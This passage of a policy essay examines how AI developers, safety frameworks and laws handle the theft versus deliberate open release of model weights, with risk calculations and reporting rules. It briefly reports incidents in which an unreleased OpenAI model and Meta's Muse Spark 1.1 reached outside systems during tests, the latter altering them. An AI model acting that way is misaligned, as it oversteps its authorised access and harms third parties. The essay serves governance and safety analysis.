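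Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The risk framework that Concordia wrote with Z.ai presents the release as an example of choosing the right channel. The delay set a useful precedent but probably achieved little by either of the standards above.

The two-week wait was useful for learning only if a bad result would have stopped the release. Z.ai announced the length of the wait at the outset, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), which suggests that it expected to publish. The wait also gave defenders very little time to prepare. Landolt and colleagues use an average of 63 days for companies to fix a known flaw. If the times vary as in Commey's model, only about 20% of fixes would be in place after 14 days, even if defenders knew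 about every flaw on the first day.

Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control of the model once it released the weights. Its licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service, so a small start-up selling a version without safeguards would not need one. The hardware needed to run the model is a bigger obstacle. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer has.

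Three days after the announcement, Greg Brockman, president of Z.ai's competitor OpenAI, warned that open models with hacking skills this close to the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI requires organisations to register before using its own most capable hacking models. Unlike Z.ai's delay, this restriction has no fixed end, so OpenAI can keep it until defenders are ready, or loosen it and tighten it again.

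A month earlier, Moonshot AI had left a similar interval with Kimi K3, opening hosted access on 16 July and publishing the weights eleven days later. Moonshot may have needed the time for technical preparation, so the gap isn't evidence of a safety delay. That July, American and British government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 ExploitBench tasks. The most serious outcome was running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 tasks on average. A hosted period would get its value from an independent test of this kind, done while the weights are still closed and with a result that could stop the release.

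Even these short delays are unusual. Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI published the weights of Llama 3.1, R1 and gpt-oss on the day they announced them. OpenAI had tested gpt-oss beforehand, however, and a developer can learn as much before an announcement as after it. But outside defenders can use the time before release only if somebody gives them the model.

### Theft and the decision to train

A developer can't delay a theft to gather more information, because it doesn't control when the theft happens. But it chooses when to train a dangerous model and how long to keep it, so it can put off training and storing such a model until its security is good enough.

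Suppose a model would bring the same benefit each year, and the chance of theft is 10% this year but 2% next year, once better security is in place. A developer that trains now has an 11.8% chance of losing the weights over the two years. If it waits a year, the chance is 2%. Waiting gives up one year's benefit and avoids 9.8 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile if a theft would do harm more than about ten times as large as the model's yearly benefit. A theft could easily do that much harm if the model could help an amateur start an epidemic, but it might not if the model mainly writes better code.

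The calculation assumes that nobody else builds a similar model in the meantime and that security improves on schedule. RAND thought companies were years away from being able to keep out the most capable states, so a company that stopped training until then would fall far behind its competitors. A shorter delay to fix one weakness, such as too many employees having access to the weights, is more realistic.

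A developer can reverse training, unlike publication. Until someone copies the weights, the developer can delete them or move them to a machine with no network connection. Deleting a finished model may mean paying to train it again, while offline storage keeps it available at little cost. Offline storage particularly suits test versions that don't refuse requests, which the developer needs only occasionally.

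A developer can also test whether its security is ready without putting a dangerous model at risk. Before training begins, it can store a worthless file the size of the model's weights on the servers that will hold them, under the same rules, and pay a skilled team to steal it. If the team succeeds, the developer learns what to fix. If it fails, that is some evidence of good security, though a hired team working for a few weeks can't show what an intelligence agency could do in several years.

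## What safety frameworks and laws now require

A developer that delays training until its security is good enough has to define "good enough". Most leading AI companies have written their own definitions in policies that set capability thresholds and list the precautions for each. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve such policies. Eleven contain measures to protect model weights, but only nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Some companies have therefore promised to protect their weights without saying when they would halt development if they couldn't.

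### Four companies' thresholds

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the 2025 policies of Google DeepMind and Meta.

| Policy | What triggers protection of the weights | Attackers covered | If security isn't ready | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; automation of AI research | Small teams at the lowest threshold, leading states at the highest | Anthropic promises a delay only in two competitive situations | No rule |
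| OpenAI, version 2 | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Not specified | No deployment until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risk | No separate threshold, but OpenAI compared a worst-case gpt-oss with High |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse and AI research | Those at RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on the capability | Conditions for halting deployment and development | No separate threshold |
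| Meta, 2025 | "High" or "critical" risk of enabling a catastrophe | Not specified | Development stops at critical risk that Meta can't mitigate | None at high or critical risk |

For each threshold, Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take itself and those it thinks every leading developer should take. A model reaches the lowest threshold if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The developer should then have a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. It also needs precautions against opportunistic thieves, such as central control over the outside software on its computers.

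A higher threshold covers models that could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon of this kind. Another threshold, for AI research, covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. For both, Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4, which should stop standard operations by leading state hacking groups. At the research threshold, the developer should also guard against malicious employees with the most access, up to and including the chief executive.

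Anthropic doesn't commit to SL4, however. To address the risk of new weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more kinds of use. For automated research, it promises ambitious security projects, complete logs of its AI development and published risk reports. It argues that if one careful company stopped developing AI, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

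Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving a model that has reached the research threshold. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained, while Anthropic's own protections are worse. Neither promise applies if several companies are about level and one of them has poor security, which may well be the normal state of the industry.

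*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI, says it is better for a company to be honest about these limits than to make promises it won't keep. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic can still pause voluntarily. In November 2026 it delayed the training of its latest model by at least six weeks, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive said he could extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. CyberScoop says the delay was meant to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, which need not involve theft of the weights. The delay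 shows that Anthropic will sometimes pause without a binding promise, but it does not show that poor protection of the weights alone would lead it to do so.

In May 2025 Anthropic also decided that its current protections, known as ASL-3, no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It reasoned that the danger at the lowest weapons threshold came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal the weights.

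This makes sense if the thief keeps the file. But an insider who posts it online can reach as many people as any jailbreak could, and Anthropic can't fix the problem afterwards. It is only moderately reassuring that few employees are capable of this, since one acting alone could cause the same harm.

The company had already planned controls in 2024 that would help against such a person (Anthropic, 2026). It planned to end permanent access to the weights and give staff temporary access only after they gave a reason, used a hardware key and got a colleague's approval. It also planned to plant fake weights as bait. An alarm on a fake file could reveal an intruder before the real weights are stolen.

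OpenAI requires security controls while it is developing a model that reaches its High threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to the next threshold, Critical. The commentary also recommends that OpenAI say which attackers it plans to withstand. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether "appropriate" security means keeping out a criminal gang or an intelligence service.

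The gap at Critical soon mattered. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of one type of training after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company was also preparing another version of its framework. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. With suitable tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

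Google DeepMind ties its recommendations to RAND's security levels, from SL2 for models that could help with weapons to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. This makes them easier to check than OpenAI's. But SL2 is only expected to stop professionals looking for easy targets, which seems low for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

Meta's 2025 policy is the only one of the four that applies the same threshold directly to theft and release. If it rates a model high risk, Meta keeps the model within a core research team, protects it from theft and doesn't publish it. However, Meta reserves its critical level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a dangerous model could fall below that level if an equivalent exists elsewhere. Meta has since adopted a new policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Tse and colleagues cite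 its second version as an example of a developer acknowledging that the monitoring of released models is still underdeveloped.

### A safety case that assumes no theft

Phrases such as "strong argument" and "sufficiently reduced" don't specify how a developer should calculate the risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives one method for hosted models. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

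The yearly risk is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the expected number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* days of work, and *f*(*t*) is the distribution of how long novices are willing to work. The developer estimates *R* without the model and again with the safeguarded model. The difference is the risk that the model adds.

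In this calculation, safeguards reduce risk by costing the attacker time. A novice who needs *r* answers and can use *Q* of them a day needs *r*/*Q* days with an unguarded model. Getting around the safeguards takes a further *E*(*r*) days. The chance of success is the same but comes later:

*p*ₛ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ᵤ(*r*/*Q*)

Here *p*ₛ is the chance of success with the safeguarded model and *p*ᵤ is the chance with the unguarded one. To estimate *E*(*r*), the developer pays skilled testers to extract forbidden answers and records how long they take. The developer adds a time penalty whenever it would have banned a tester's account.

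For example, suppose 10 novices a year make an attempt, and each needs 100 answers and can use two a day. With an unguarded model, this takes 50 days. If jailbreaking adds a day per answer, it takes 150 days with the safeguarded model. If 40% of novices would keep going for 50 days, 5% would keep going for 150, and everyone who gets all the answers succeeds, we'd expect 4 successes a year with the unguarded model and 0.5 with the safeguarded one. If 0.2 would have happened without any model, the safeguarded model adds 0.3 successes a year.

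Safeguards can become less effective after release, so Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that keeps testing them and fixes any dangerous weakness within a month. They used example values to simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. Risk took three months to exceed the acceptable limit, because novices need time to carry out their plans. A developer that restricts access within a month would therefore act in time.

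The argument relies on the safeguards staying in place. Clymer and colleagues expect this because nobody outside the developer seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. That judgement is reasonable for a novice with $30,000, although AI attackers may make it less so. It is much less reasonable for a state or a criminal gang. If a thief publishes the weights, novices also don't have to steal them.

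Theft could enter the calculation as a separate branch. Let *h* be the yearly chance of losing the weights and *k* the chance that the thief keeps them secret. The total added risk is

(1 − *h*) × *U*ₕ + *h* × [*k* × *U*ₖ + (1 − *k*) × *U*ₚ]

where *U*ₕ is the risk added by the hosted model, *U*ₖ the risk added by a secret copy and *U*ₚ the risk added by public weights. In the example, *U*ₕ is 0.3 successes a year and *U*ₚ is 3.8 (4 − 0.2). Suppose a secret copy does as much harm as one success a year, *h* is 2% and *k* is 80%. The total is then about 0.325. If the acceptable limit is 0.32, the developer would pass without the theft branch and fail with it.

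*U*ₖ needs its own estimates because a state has more skill, different targets and no need to spend months jailbreaking the model. The developer should also report the branches separately, because averaging them can make a 2% chance of a very bad year look like a small increase in risk every year. In the example, the added risk if the weights become public is 3.8, nearly 12 times the limit, and the developer can't reduce it by restricting access.

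For open release, the developer sets *h* to 1 and *k* to 0 in the same formula, leaving only *U*ₚ. The developer could still argue that publication helps defenders, which would lower the damage from an attack or its chance of success. Clymer and colleagues explain how to include this effect in their model but leave the argument for it outside the safety case.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

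Tse and colleagues wrote their November 2026 framework specifically for open release. It recommends stricter thresholds for open models than for hosted ones. This recommendation goes against the interest of its co-author Z.ai, which develops open-weight models.

The framework bases thresholds on four dimensions:

- deployment environment (*E*), meaning where and under what oversight people use the model
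- threat source (*T*), meaning who or what could cause harm
- enabling capability (*C*), meaning what the model makes possible without further safeguards
- societal resilience (*R*), meaning how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm

A model crosses the threshold when *E*, *T* and *C* together exceed what *R* can absorb. Publishing the weights makes the environment harder to control and gives more kinds of attackers access, so a published model should cross the threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

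Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower. They recommend an overall judgement instead of a test for each dimension, which allows for interactions between dimensions but makes it hard to prove that a developer chose the wrong threshold. *R* is also hard to apply because, they write, the same model could be acceptable in one society and unacceptable in another, and a developer can't publish weights only to well-prepared societies. If vaccines and network defences are good in one country and poor in another, the threshold has to be set to protect the second.

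Developers also have to judge a model's capability by the most that someone could get out of the weights, not by what the released version does by default. The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. Any of the stronger groups could remove the model's safeguards and pass it on to ordinary users. Developers should therefore test the model against retraining, direct editing, merging with other models and other kinds of tampering, and give auditors full access to the weights. Developers should repeat the affected tests after a material change, such as to the training data or the tools the model can use.

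The results place the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips the model's safeguards or maliciously retrains it, and the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra measures, such as staged release, access for vetted researchers or hosting the model while the developer considers publication. In the red zone, the developer suspends or postpones release.

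Staged release is a weak spot in the yellow zone. Limiting access reduces the risk while the limits last, but if the last stage is full publication, it removes them all. Unless testing or better defences have reduced the risk in the meantime, a yellow model then becomes as dangerous as if the developer had published it at once. The last stage should therefore have to meet the green standard. The framework doesn't give a zone for GLM-5.3 at the time Z.ai published its weights.

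The framework also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model ahead of them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only lighter measures. This saves small developers unnecessary work but could become too lenient as the leading models improve. GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models in cybersecurity but could still build complete attacks by itself. Its danger depended on what it could do to existing networks, which don't become safer just because a better closed model exists.

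If new evidence puts a model in the red zone after its weights are published, the developer can no longer suspend its release, and the framework instead prescribes "ecosystem-level responses". The measures it describes elsewhere include tracing modified copies, sharing warnings, and having hosting sites check who their users are and monitor use. None of these undoes the release, so developers should be more cautious before releasing a model that might later be classified as red.

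Tse and colleagues leave out loss-of-control risks, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes, because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases these risks more than hosting does. But open release makes such a fault harder to correct, even if it doesn't make one more likely.

### Reporting a theft

Laws have started to make companies' safety policies legally binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, as METR's excerpts show. Developers set most of the thresholds themselves, so a company that promises less has less to comply with. Anthropic's retreat from unconditional promises is therefore legally relevant too.

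OpenAI covers these duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It has sections on security and on reporting incidents to outsiders, and its risk categories include harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation and that some internal practices go further than the law requires.

The rules differ on when a developer has to report a theft. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it defines these by their harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A theft of weights that has not yet caused harm doesn't clearly qualify. Companies may also sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights,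 within five days of learning about it. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

SB 53 also covers unauthorised access to model weights and their exfiltration, but only if this results in death or bodily injury. The developer must then report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

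The injury condition makes this rule nearly useless as a warning. In California, a developer that discovers a theft can lawfully wait until somebody is hurt before reporting it under this provision. If an intelligence service uses the stolen model quietly, the duty to report might never apply.

New York's legislature first passed a broader bill in 2025, which counted theft, accidental release and escape of the weights as incidents if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even before any harm occurred. Legislators later brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law, so a theft that has hurt nobody is probably not reportable in New York either. From 1 January 2027, developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is much better than California's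 15 days, but it will help little if the 72 hours start only after someone is hurt.

Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect on the same day. Its main addition, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), is annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor could find weak controls on the weights before anyone exploits them, whereas an incident report comes afterwards.

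None of these rules treats a deliberate open release as an incident like theft, even though it gives everyone the weights. Most of the developer's duties come before the release. In California, for example, a developer must publish information about a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model. In the EU, according to Tse and colleagues, providers of open models with systemic risk must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

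### Withdrawing a model after publication

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to order a restriction or withdrawal is strong for a hosted model, since the provider can cut off all its European users within hours, as Anthropic did worldwide with Fable 5.

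The Commission could make the provider of an open model close its own service and download page. It might also get law-abiding hosting sites and companies in Europe to stop supplying the model. But the provider can't delete copies that people have already downloaded, however large the fine. The Commission's power is therefore most useful before the weights are published, when the threat of a fine could persuade a developer to test the model properly or keep the weights closed.

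The US debate in 2026 has been about whether open models should be reviewed at all. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review that apparently excludes them. He attributes this partly to a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, after some officials suggested restrictions on Chinese open models. He adds that the programme is voluntary mostly in name, because a company that refuses could face export controls or other measures.

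MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but thinks they need the same review as closed ones. His best example is Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test and altered them. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. It would be odd to require less testing of 1.2 when Meta would have less control over it.

Opponents reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because bad actors will remove them. Developers can answer this objection by testing the version without safeguards, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. MacCarthy answers instead that people can also get around closed models' safeguards through fine-tuning and distillation. This answer is weaker because a closed model's provider can screen fine-tuning data and close accounts.

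MacCarthy also argues that banning a dangerous open model could work even after it is published. American law reaches the big hosting sites and cloud companies, and driving the model underground would make it less attractive to ordinary users and firms. He compares this with bans on guns and child abuse material, which reduce harm without stopping every criminal.

When Runway abandoned Stable Diffusion 1.5, copies stayed on Hugging Face largely because nothing forced the site to remove them. A legal ban could have changed that. But a ban would be least effective against a foreign state or a gang with its own chips. It would also take the model away from law-abiding defenders while some attackers kept it, so a late ban could make matters worse.

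MacCarthy accepts that foreign servers are a problem and proposes cooperation with China. He argues that Chinese developers would have a reason to accept common rules if safety review were a condition for selling any model in the United States. This could work for companies that want American customers, but the review would have to happen before a release.

### Whether theft and release face the same standard

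Theft and open release can both put a model's weights on public sites, where the developer can't withdraw them. A company may spend heavily to keep a model from criminals and later release it publicly, which gives criminals access too. To be consistent, the company needs to explain in its policy what changed between the two decisions.

A company's security spending gives a rough idea of how bad it thinks the theft of its model weights would be. Suppose it pays $40 million a year to cut the chance of theft from 10% to 2%. That makes sense only if avoiding the theft is worth at least $500 million to it ($40 million / 0.08). Much of that may be commercial loss, since a competitor could profit from the stolen model, and a company that publishes its weights has accepted this loss. But if $200 million of it is harm to the public, publishing the weights should bring at least $200 million in benefits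 to justify the same harm.

The best reason to treat open release differently from theft is that theft may help only the thief, while release also helps researchers, hospitals and small companies. Another good reason is that a developer can test the model and warn defenders before a release but not before a theft. Theft also tends to give the model to someone already willing to break the law. These differences could justify a developer publishing a model it had recently guarded from thieves, especially if an equivalent open model has since appeared.

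Consent is a weaker reason to treat theft and open release differently. The developer agrees to a release but not to a theft, which matters for ownership and punishment. But the people who might be harmed by an attack using the model have agreed to neither, and they have no reason to prefer an attacker who downloaded the weights legally to one who stole them.

One reason to be stricter about releasing model weights than about the risk of theft is that release is certain to give everyone the model. If the consequences were equally bad, releasing a model would carry 50 times the expected harm of a 2% chance that it is stolen and then published. A 2% chance could therefore be acceptable under a rule that doesn't necessarily allow release.

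SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. Signatories to the EU Code commit to protecting a model from theft until they publish its weights or securely delete them. Lifting this duty at publication is sensible in itself, but without a strict test for release, a company that finds its model too expensive to guard could end the duty by publishing the weights.

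The EU Code partly prevents this, because signatories must judge a model's systemic risks acceptable, taking into account how they distribute it, before putting it on the market. The Code also applies marginal risk to theft by exempting a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. A strong open release can therefore remove the duty to secure many weaker closed models. But the exemption compares capabilities in general. A model that is weaker overall might still be better at one dangerous task, so the comparison should cover each dangerous ability separately.

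Developers could use one test for both theft and open release. Before publishing a model, a developer would assume that every group it now tries to keep out already has the weights and has removed the refusals. If it would still want to keep the weights from any of those groups, it would have to show that the public benefits of release outweigh the harm that group could do, or keep the weights closed. If it no longer has a safety reason to keep anyone out, it could publish the weights and stop paying to guard them.
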